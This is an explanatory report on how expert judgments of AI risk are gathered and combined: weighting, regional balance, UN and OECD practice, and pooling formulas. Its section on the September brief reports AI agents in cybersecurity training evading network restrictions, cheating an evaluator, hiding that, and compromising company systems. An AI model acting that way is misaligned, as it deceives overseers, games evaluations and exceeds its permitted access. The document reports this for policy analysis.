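# Combining expert judgments of AI risk when calibration and representativeness conflict

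## What are international bodies asking experts, and where does the conflict arise?

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for getting experts to state their uncertainty as numbers. Nuclear engineers, seismologists and public health agencies use it when they need an estimate but have too little data to calculate one. Researchers now also use it for artificial intelligence (AI), and the international bodies that advise governments on AI have to decide how to interpret the results. Experts on a panel rarely give the same answer, so analysts must decide how much weight to give each one. One principle is to give more weight to experts whose earlier estimates proved reliable. Another is to make the panel, or the weights on its answers, represent a wider group, such as the world's regions. Both principles are reasonable, but they can produce different numbers from the same panel.

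### Why governments ask

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" in its *Preliminary Report*. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the evidence may arrive only after the time to decide has passed.

Part of the difficulty is that AI is advancing quickly and expert opinion is shifting too. The panel's members report that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematical problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares surveys that asked AI researchers when artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do, will arrive. The median answer was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from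 2023. It is still unclear whether the researchers had learned something in between or were placing the date the usual 15 to 25 years away.

Past cases are also scarce. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every year, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape their operators' control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Some of these, such as cybercrime, have precedents to base an estimate on. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical rate, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and the concentration of power.

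The limited evidence available comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking countries and may not apply elsewhere. The UN panel gives employment as an example. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative decline in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect. A labour minister in Kenya or Bolivia can't assume that either figure applies there. Someone who knows the local economy has to judge which case is closer, if either is.

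Risk modellers also turn to expert judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) would ideally use a formula that converts measured AI capabilities directly into risk, but it judges the links too complex and has experts estimate the components instead, as the nuclear power industry does. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol et al., 2010) calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence, while acknowledging that critics doubt its validity.

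### What an expert's answer looks like

Some surveys of experts produce no probabilities. For its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body commissioned a poll of 348 experts from 68 countries, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, and 71% chose "concerned" or "very concerned". A government can learn from these ratings what worries people, but unlike probabilities, the ratings can't be checked against later events.

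A target question is one that the assessment needs answered and whose answer nobody yet knows. For some target questions, the expert gives a single probability that an event will happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved one of them. The median expert gave 60%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The outcome of a single event is weak evidence of whether 60% was a good forecast, since events with a 60% chance often happen and often don't.

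Other target questions concern a quantity, and for these the expert gives several percentiles, commonly the 5th, 50th and 95th. The expert thinks the true value has a one in twenty chance of falling below the 5th percentile and is equally likely to fall above or below the 50th. The range from the 5th to the 95th is called a 90% interval because the expert thinks it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Murphy and colleagues used the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles instead. When asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert put the 50th percentile at 18% and the 25th at 9%, which means a three in four chance that the share will be at least 9%.

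Saeri and colleagues used a third format. Each expert distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. On average the experts put 21.5 points on "catastrophic" for dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons or deceiving people, if nobody adds new safeguards. The figure depends heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which here covered more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, one of which set the bar at 800 million deaths, gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. They were partly different people answering a much narrower question, so a reader can learn very little from comparing the figures.

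### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities, and analysts then look up the true values and find that only five intervals contain them, when about nine should. If the ten questions are independent, a well-calibrated expert would do that badly in only about one in six hundred such tests, so overconfidence is a much more likely explanation.

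A second expert gives ranges that contain the true value nine times out of ten, but they are as wide as "AI will assist between 1% and 95% of work hours." That answer is probably correct, but it doesn't help a labour ministry. The second expert lacks informativeness, which measures how narrow the stated uncertainty is compared with a vague baseline. A useful expert is both calibrated and informative, but calibration comes first because a narrow interval in the wrong place does more harm than a wide one.

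Analysts can measure informativeness as soon as the experts answer, but to measure calibration they need the true answers, which for most target questions take years to learn or never become known. They therefore add calibration questions, also called seed questions, from the experts' own field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know but the experts do not. In a World Health Organization (WHO) study of foodborne disease, one such question asked for the average blood lead level that a 2010 UN review had reported for children in Nigeria. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their scores on such questions, and he calls calibration "statistical accuracy".

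The WHO study also shows that a confident manner is a poor substitute for a test of accuracy. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) found that the study's 72 experts tended to be less accurate when they gave narrower intervals, with a rank correlation of −0.40 between the scores for accuracy and narrowness. Only four of the 72 scored high enough that a statistical test would not reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated, compared with 29% of experts in similar studies, though the WHO experts were new to the method and answered remotely.

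### Three meanings of representativeness

Representativeness is how closely a panel, or the weighting of its answers, matches a named group. People who call for a representative panel may have different groups in mind.

They may mean the informed expert community. Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit from this community, seeking the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. No census of this community exists, so it is hard to say whether a sample resembles it. Saeri and colleagues, whose recruitment channels included an open self-nomination form, warn that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. An accurate sample of the community could also be very uneven geographically. According to the UN panel, institutions in the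 United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. A panel that matched the builders of these models would include hardly anyone from Africa or Latin America.

International bodies that ask for representative experts may mean experts from all the world's regions. A computer scientist who works on African languages, or a health official who has watched a screening tool succeed in one Indian state and fail in another, may know things that a developer in California does not. The UN panel gives the example of AI-powered fraud in East Africa, which might use mobile money platforms and local languages, and which safeguards designed for people with other habits could miss. Regional representation is hard to measure, though. In the Pulse Check, half of the respondents were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the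 United States, Canada and Australia, but 57% lived there, because 38 nationals of other regions had residence in the group's countries. It is also unclear whether an Indian researcher at an American laboratory speaks for Asia. Asia-Pacific nationals made up 18% of the sample, which is close to the fifth they would have if the five UN regions were represented equally, but far below the region's share of the world's population.

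Or they may mean the people AI affects. The Pulse Check's respondents singled out marginalised communities, the global South, children, women and people whose jobs AI could automate. Most people in these groups are not AI experts and have no special basis for estimating when a model will be able to design a pathogen. But they may know far better than a panel of professors what an automated benefits decision does to a household, and they have a claim to be heard on how bad a given harm would be. A body that wants this kind of representation has to decide what to ask them for, and a probability will often be the wrong thing to ask for. The UN advisory body argued for including a wide range of people mainly because policy could otherwise miss the concerns of people whom AI will still affect.

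### Where the two aims collide

Calibration is how well an expert's answers match the facts, and representativeness is how well a panel reflects a population. A panel can have one without the other. The experts with the best measured records may be concentrated in a few countries or institutions, perhaps because ability is concentrated there, or perhaps only because the testing was. Even a panel with perfect regional balance may consist of people whose judgment nobody has tested.

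The second situation is close to normal for AI, with or without the regional balance. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts had no track record as forecasters, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. Forecasters with track records are mostly superforecasters, who are chosen for unusually accurate past forecasts and usually aren't subject experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, but they earned their reputations in geopolitical tournaments, and how well that skill carries over to AI is a separate question.

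There is little reason to assume that a geographically wider panel must perform worse. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes an elicitation about Australia's Great Barrier Reef in which 76 participants answered questions whose answers could be checked. It found no clear difference in accuracy, calibration or informativeness by nationality, employer or age, though participants who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated. The groups were small and the questions concerned a single reef, so the result settles nothing about AI. It does suggest that calibration and representativeness conflict only in some circumstances, when good scores happen to correlate with home region or when a region has so few tested experts that one poor score leaves it unrepresented.

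### Recruiting, weighting and reporting

Analysts make three separate decisions between listing experts and publishing a figure, and calibration and representativeness conflict to a different degree in each.

When an international body recruits experts, calibration and representativeness compete mainly for money and time, since it can invite both well-tested and under-represented people. The shortage of suitable experts is a tighter limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports workshop participants' concerns that few experts know both AI development and a risk domain, and that elicitation is expensive. Recruiters also rely on their own networks and on reputation. The Pulse Check's organisers started from UN contacts, then kept adding people from less represented regions while the survey was open. Reputation is a weak guide to accuracy. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011),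 Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in which 123 life scientists ranked one another and then answered factual questions. The rankings generally followed experience and, less regularly, publications and qualifications, but they did not reliably predict who came closest to the truth. In four of the six workshops, better-regarded experts did somewhat better after discussion, so standing may carry some information, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. An institution that invites only eminent experts cannot compare their accuracy with that of the people it left out.

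Weights determine how much each expert's answer counts, and because they must add up to one, raising one expert's weight lowers another's. In an invented panel of ten experts, eight from Europe and North America put the chance of some harm at 10%, and two from Africa put it at 30%. Equal weighting, which counts every expert the same, gives 14%. Regional weighting, which fixes each region's share regardless of how many experts it has, gives 20% if each group gets half the weight. Performance weighting, which counts experts in proportion to their scores on calibration questions, gives 10% if only experts in the larger group have passing scores. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because it gives the most influence to whichever region received the most invitations.

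In practice, the gaps can be smaller. In the Pulse Check, average concern ranged from 3.79 among Asia-Pacific respondents to 4.26 among African respondents, with an overall mean of 3.98. Giving the five regions equal weight raises the mean only to 4.01, because the higher and lower regions nearly cancel out. The regions differed more on particular questions. For instance, unintended autonomous actions by AI systems averaged 2.95 in the Western group and 3.28 among everyone else.

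When a body reports results to governments, it is under less pressure to choose one figure, because it can publish several or the whole range of answers. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, which a median alone hides. A margin of error may not show it either. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around their 21.5% estimate, but that range expresses uncertainty about the panel's average and would narrow as more experts joined, even if they disagreed just as sharply. Breaking results down by region shows more but is risky because some groups are tiny. The Pulse Check, for example, had only 13 respondents from Eastern Europe. The UN panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, so its members can publish the spread, though a ministry setting a budget may still ask them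 which number to use.

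## How do international AI bodies combine expert views today?

The UN panel's members have published no probabilities of their own, so the panel can't yet tell a ministry which number to use. They work on a text until enough of them can accept it. The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment backed by about 30 countries and organisations, is also a text, but a single chair is responsible for its content. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, comes closer to formal elicitation because it has asked experts to rate what AI can do and combined their ratings by a stated rule.

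### Who sits on the UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025, resolution 79/325) sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people based on expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so.

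More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. This satisfied the rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

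Based on the nationalities listed in the preliminary report, 15 members come from the Western European and Others Group, 10 from Asia-Pacific, 8 from Africa, 4 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 from Eastern Europe. An equal split would give each of the five UN regions 8. A split by population would give Asia-Pacific more than 20, but the limit of two members per nationality makes that hard to reach. China has two members and India has one, although the two countries have more than a third of the world's people.

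The same limit allows the United States only two seats, so the panel can't mirror the people who build AI. But in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies.

The selectors looked for expertise and balance but did not test how well candidates judge uncertain questions. In practice, "outstanding expertise" means a strong record and a good reputation, and Burgman and colleagues found that these do not reliably predict whose judgments are most accurate.

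### A broad consensus

The Assembly's resolution gives the UN panel's 40 members no voting rule, no definition of consensus and no provision for minority views. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write its rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of member states does this in the bodies that assess climate change and biodiversity for governments.

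The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report at the start of July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. In a disclaimer, the panel describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably should be "unanimous".

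A reader can't tell from this how much disagreement there was, which a government would want to know. For example, the members stated that current oversight mechanisms cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents. That sentence and the disclaimer could read the same whether 38 members accepted the claim and 2 had doubts, or 25 accepted it and 15 had doubts.

The members are more open about what nobody knows. They list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

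- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy
- the effects on jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- the environmental cost
- the supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- the effects on individuals and societies over time

A list of gaps is useful to research funders, but it doesn't record disagreement. Two experts can read the same evidence on AI agents and differ widely in how worried they are, and such differences can persist even where evidence is plentiful. The seven gaps don't include loss of control, although the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed disagreed more about risks of that type than about familiar ones. The members present the list only as examples, so the omission may mean little.

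### The one elicitation in the report

The only formal elicitation of experts in the preliminary report is in the pages on the economy, and it was conducted by others. The members first set out how far economic forecasts diverge. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. The members then cite a large elicitation of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters about the United States. Its median forecast is growth of roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

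They also relay the finding that most of the disagreement lies within scenarios, so experts told to assume the same speed of AI progress still disagree about its effect on the economy. A finance ministry learns more from this than from a median alone, and it suggests that better forecasts of AI capabilities would not resolve the disagreement.

The 1.2% figure is harder to use, and the main text and the footnote describe it differently. In the main text, it is AI's contribution to productivity. In the footnote, it is the median forecast of total productivity growth from the economists alone. American productivity would presumably grow somewhat without AI, so the two descriptions imply quite different effects of AI. The cautious estimate of "under 1%" is a total for ten years, while 1.2% is an annual rate, which would compound to almost 13% over a decade. An official who compared the two numbers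 directly would wrongly conclude that the forecasts nearly agree.

The UN panel gives no probabilities for the largest harms, either its own or other people's. Its members write that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they don't specify how likely "may" is. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, choose from likelihood terms that each stand for a numerical range. The UN panel's remit may partly explain the lack of probabilities. The Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and polling the members for probabilities would arguably be new research. The remit clearly allows the panel to cite an elicitation run by someone else, as it does in the economics pages.

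### The September brief

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, a short document on a single issue. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes an incident at the AI company OpenAI. Between May and July, according to the brief, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

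The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could have said how much the incident should raise estimates of the risk of worse ones, but its members declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that they do not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That warning is sensible, since people easily mistake "no estimate" for "low risk", but governments still have to make their own estimates.

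The members write in the brief that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others think such outcomes highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote this passage and object that its apparent neutrality serves to justify concern about a contested scenario. They think governments already have enough grounds to act, because companies are liable for the damage their systems do. That argument works for damage that has already happened, but an insurer setting a premium or a government deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs an estimate of how likely damage is, even if the range is wide.

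Oweke notes that thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel published this brief as an advance unedited version. The panel promises to list earlier versions alongside updates, so readers will be able to see what changed.

### What the critics want changed

A week after the UN panel's preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's members had smoothed over disagreements that their mandate required them to document. They want the panel to publish how it decides when members disagree, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. They also ask for calibrated confidence language, so that readers can see how strong the evidence for each competing view is. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel,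 so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the panel.

The critics' complaint about priorities also bears on how experts' views are weighted. The panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and the critics say this matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Without an account of how the panel ranked topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' interests. A committee that writes by discussion still gives some people more influence than others, but it doesn't record how much.

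Asking the panel to write its rules and its report in the same three months was a lot, and doing everything the critics wanted, including publishing records of deliberation, would have slowed the work. With little extra work, though, the panel's forty members could have marked each headline finding as one they accept, accept with reservations or reject, and the panel could have published the counts.

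Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that it seek consensus first, fall back on a two-thirds majority if necessary, and note dissenting opinions. A vote would weight all members equally, so the result would depend on who holds the seats. With 40 members, a two-thirds majority takes 27 votes, so 14 members could block a finding, and the Western group has 15. Members aren't supposed to vote by region, and there is no sign that they would, but a panel that adopted this rule would have to defend its regional balance more carefully than it does now.

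Oweke describes the underlying problem as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments trust a body that represents diverse national contexts and responds to their priorities, while scientists trust one with rigorous methods and freedom from political pressure. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and nominating its experts, and the global North opposed any channel for government influence. Legitimacy in this sense overlaps heavily with regional representativeness. Oweke asks for good methods of selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, and Tucker and colleagues ask for transparency, but neither asks whether the members' judgments have proved accurate. Credibility does not ensure calibration, because an assessment that depends on judgment wherever evidence is thin can be open and independent but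 still badly calibrated.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in September in the British newspaper *Byline Times*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses. Ahmed wrote that the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. The panel's published rules require members to declare any interest that could create a conflict and to serve in a personal capacity. In July, Tucker and colleagues had already pointed out that the individual declarations were not public, and that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

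A tie to a donor doesn't show that anyone's judgment was biased, and Tucker and colleagues say explicitly that they have no evidence of capture. Known ties are easier to handle when expert views are combined with explicit weights, because analysts can recompute the result without a conflicted expert and see whether it changes. They can't remove one person's influence from a negotiated text, so a conflicted member has to step aside beforehand, and the critics found no rules on when that should happen.

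The panel has some protection because the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the members on content. But it still seems to lack a published rule for handling disagreement. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their objections. The panel's next deadline is the annual report for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's yearly meeting of governments on the subject, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in a review at its eighty-second session, which begins later that year.

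### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs this report too. A team of writers drafts it, and an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts. Outside reviewers also comment, including companies whose models the writers assess, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

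The writers summarise existing research, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the result, which does not necessarily represent the views of any participant or government. This avoids deadlock, but it leaves the chair and lead writers to weigh the experts' views by their own judgment and decide which objections change the text.

Participants in the International AI Safety Report have a duty to record where experts disagree, and they have taken care to describe these disagreements in words. In the January 2025 edition, for example, they wrote that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This tells a policymaker that the range of views is wide and that some of the concern rests more on severity than on probability. The report does not give the number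 of experts who hold each view or define "modest".

The writers rely mostly on other people's work when they discuss the future. The 2026 edition draws on published trends and OECD scenarios, and treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration in AI capabilities by 2030 as all plausible. Governments can use scenarios to check whether a plan would work in each future, but they need at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on preparing for one future over another.

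The two assessments are also less independent than their separate mandates suggest. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN panel's members cite the International AI Safety Report for several of their claims, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

### Expert ratings at the OECD

To find out which human skills AI could already match, the OECD used its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults' literacy and numeracy. In 2016 and again in 2021, it asked a group of 11 computer scientists whether the AI technology of the day could answer each question. It took the majority view on each question and counted how many AI would get right. By this measure, AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions and about two-thirds of the numeracy questions in 2021.

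Majority voting is simple and transparent, and it gives every expert an equal say. But a question on which the experts split six to five counts the same as one on which all 11 agree, so the total can hide disagreement. This mattered little for literacy, where the experts largely agreed, but on numeracy they split into two groups, one much more optimistic than the other.

To investigate the split, the organisers brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI and gave the experts more information about the test. Much of the disagreement remained, but its source became clearer. Some experts had imagined a separate system tuned to each type of question, and others one general system for the whole test. They were answering different questions, so equal or performance-based weighting would only have averaged the answers. This is a strong argument for letting experts discuss what a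 question means before anyone combines their numbers.

The OECD later changed its approach. In 2025 it published AI capability indicators that more than 50 experts had developed over about five years. The indicators describe AI on nine scales, such as language, vision and problem solving, each with five levels. The experts place current systems on these scales using benchmarks where good ones exist and their own judgment where benchmarks are missing.

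This method is much easier to use for capability than for risk. A researcher who doubts a rating can give the numeracy questions to a current model and count the right answers. The result won't show who was right about the technology of 2021, but it gives experts regular feedback on whether they tend to rate AI too high or too low. Experts who estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 get no such feedback while their estimates are still useful.

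## How are several probabilities turned into one?

The OECD could count votes because its experts answered yes or no. When experts give probabilities, analysts need a formula to combine those probabilities, and several formulas are available even if every expert gets equal weight.

### Four formulas

The simplest is the linear pool, the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. With n experts and equal weights, it is

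P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

With unequal weights, analysts multiply each probability by the expert's weight and add up the results.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the average of the two middle ones if the number of experts is even.

The third formula uses odds. An expert who gives an event probability p gives it odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25, or one to four. The geometric mean of odds is

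O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and O / (1 + O) turns the result back into a probability. People also call this "averaging the log-odds", because multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms.

Quantile averaging combines experts' estimates of a quantity. The combined 5th percentile is the average of the experts' 5th percentiles, and likewise for the 50th and the 95th. The linear pool can also combine such estimates, but it averages the probabilities that the experts give to each range of values, and the result can look very different. Suppose one expert's 90% interval for the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030 is 5% to 15%, and another's is 35% to 45%. Quantile averaging gives 20% to 30%, a range that both experts think almost impossible. If both experts have bell-shaped distributions, the linear pool gives about 6% to 44%, with two humps and very little probability between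 them.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging quantiles give distributions with the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. Taylor and Meng count the linear pool's wide spread as a limitation. That is true if the experts are well calibrated, but if they are overconfident, the extra width makes up for some of their overconfidence. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 elicitation studies and found that a statistical test would reject the quantile average as inaccurate at the 5% level in 28 of them. Cooke invented a rival method, but that is unlikely to explain a failure rate of more than half.

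### Rare events

For events of middling probability, the choice among the first three rules hardly matters. For rare events it can matter a great deal, as two invented panels of three experts show:

| Rule | Experts say 40%, 50%, 70% | Experts say 0.1%, 1%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Median | 50% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 53.7% | 1.6% |

If the rare event would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $10.4 billion under the linear pool and $1.6 billion under the geometric mean of odds. To get the linear pool down to 1.6% by weighting alone, analysts would have to cut the third expert's weight from one-third to less than 4%. The choice of formula can therefore affect the estimate more than the choice of weights.

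*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Among the surveys of AI experts described earlier, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel reports medians and Saeri and colleagues report averages, so differences between their results may reflect the rule used as well as the panel surveyed.

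Which figure is right depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the linear pool because decisions depend on probabilities. If one expert says 1% and another says one in a billion, someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should give most weight to the possibility that the first knows something. A commenter objected that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter answered with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

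The numbers are the same in both stories, so any formula gives the same result for each. Anyone can check the odds of a lottery, but nobody can yet say whether the expert who gives AI catastrophe a 30% chance is like the confused gambler or the one who looked up the odds.

The rules also differ in how much one expert can change the result. If the first expert in the rare-event panel drops from 0.1% to 0.001%, the linear pool barely changes and the median stays at 1%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.6% to 0.35%. If the third expert rises from 30% to 60%, the linear pool nearly doubles to 20.4%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only to 2.4%. This matters for an international panel whose members have interests in the answer. The median is the hardest to manipulate, but only because it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

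### What each rule preserves

Suppose exactly one of three things will happen to AI progress by 2030: it slows, continues steadily or accelerates. Three experts each put 50% on a different outcome and 25% on each of the others. The linear pool gives each outcome a third, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%.

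Analysts can rescale the pooled probabilities to add up to 100%, but the result for one outcome then depends on which other outcomes they asked about. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example with two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. If the other options are "light rain" and "heavy rain", and the forecasters disagree about which is more likely, geometric pooling raises "no rain" to about 51.5%. In a survey with five levels of harm, the pooled probability of the worst level could likewise depend on how finely the organisers divided the milder ones.

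The linear pool avoids this problem, but its result can depend on whether analysts average the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts estimate the probability of a serious warning incident next year and of a certain harm by 2035. The first gives the incident 80%, and the harm 40% if the incident happens. The second gives 20% and 10%. If the incident happens and both experts update before analysts average their answers, the pooled probability of harm is 25%. If analysts instead average the experts' probabilities for each combination of outcomes and then update, it is 34%.

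The gap arises because the second procedure shifts weight towards the expert who thought the incident more likely. The first expert had given it four times the probability, and so ends up with four times the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that this may be a virtue, since that expert now has the better record. The shift is a small, automatic form of performance weighting. The geometric pool gives the same answer in either order, so it never shifts weight in this way.

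Mathematicians have proved that no pooling rule has all the properties one would want. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a theorem from the early 1980s, which shows that linear pools are the only rules that meet two requirements when there are more than two possible outcomes. The pool must match the experts when they agree on everything, and the pooled probability of an event must depend only on the probabilities the experts gave that event. An older theorem shows that a linear pool gives the same result whether updating happens before or after pooling, whatever the experts believe, only if one expert has all the weight. A rule can therefore have all three properties only if it ignores all but one expert. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) recommends a 1986 review by the statisticians Genest and Zidek as an overview.

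It is debatable how much this matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts an objection made by the statistician Dennis Lindley, and later by Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. That is a good answer to the updating problem, because a body can ask its experts again after a big event. It is a weaker answer when the published probabilities of slow, steady and fast progress sum to 75%, because officials will add them up.

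In risk models that multiply the probabilities of separate steps, the result also depends on whether analysts average the experts' answers before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% probability, another gives each 50%, and both think the steps are independent. If analysts average each step and then multiply, they get 30% × 30% = 9%. If they multiply within each expert's answers and then average, they get 13%. Neither number is a mistake, but a report should state which procedure its analysts used.

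Elkin and Pettigrew find one way to keep every property on their list, which is to report the experts' probabilities as a set instead of combining them. But one reckless answer widens the set, and there is no agreed way to give that answer less weight.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing an average further from 50%. The usual method is to raise the geometric mean of the odds to a power γ greater than 1. With γ = 2, a pooled probability of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 94% (odds of 16).

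Extremizing, or pushing the average closer to 0 or 1, is sometimes correct. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each concludes that the next flip has a 2/3 chance of heads. If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is the right combined answer. If they watched different flips, the group has seen two heads, and the right answer is 3/4, which no average of their estimates can reach. So analysts should average when the experts' evidence overlaps and extremize when it is separate.

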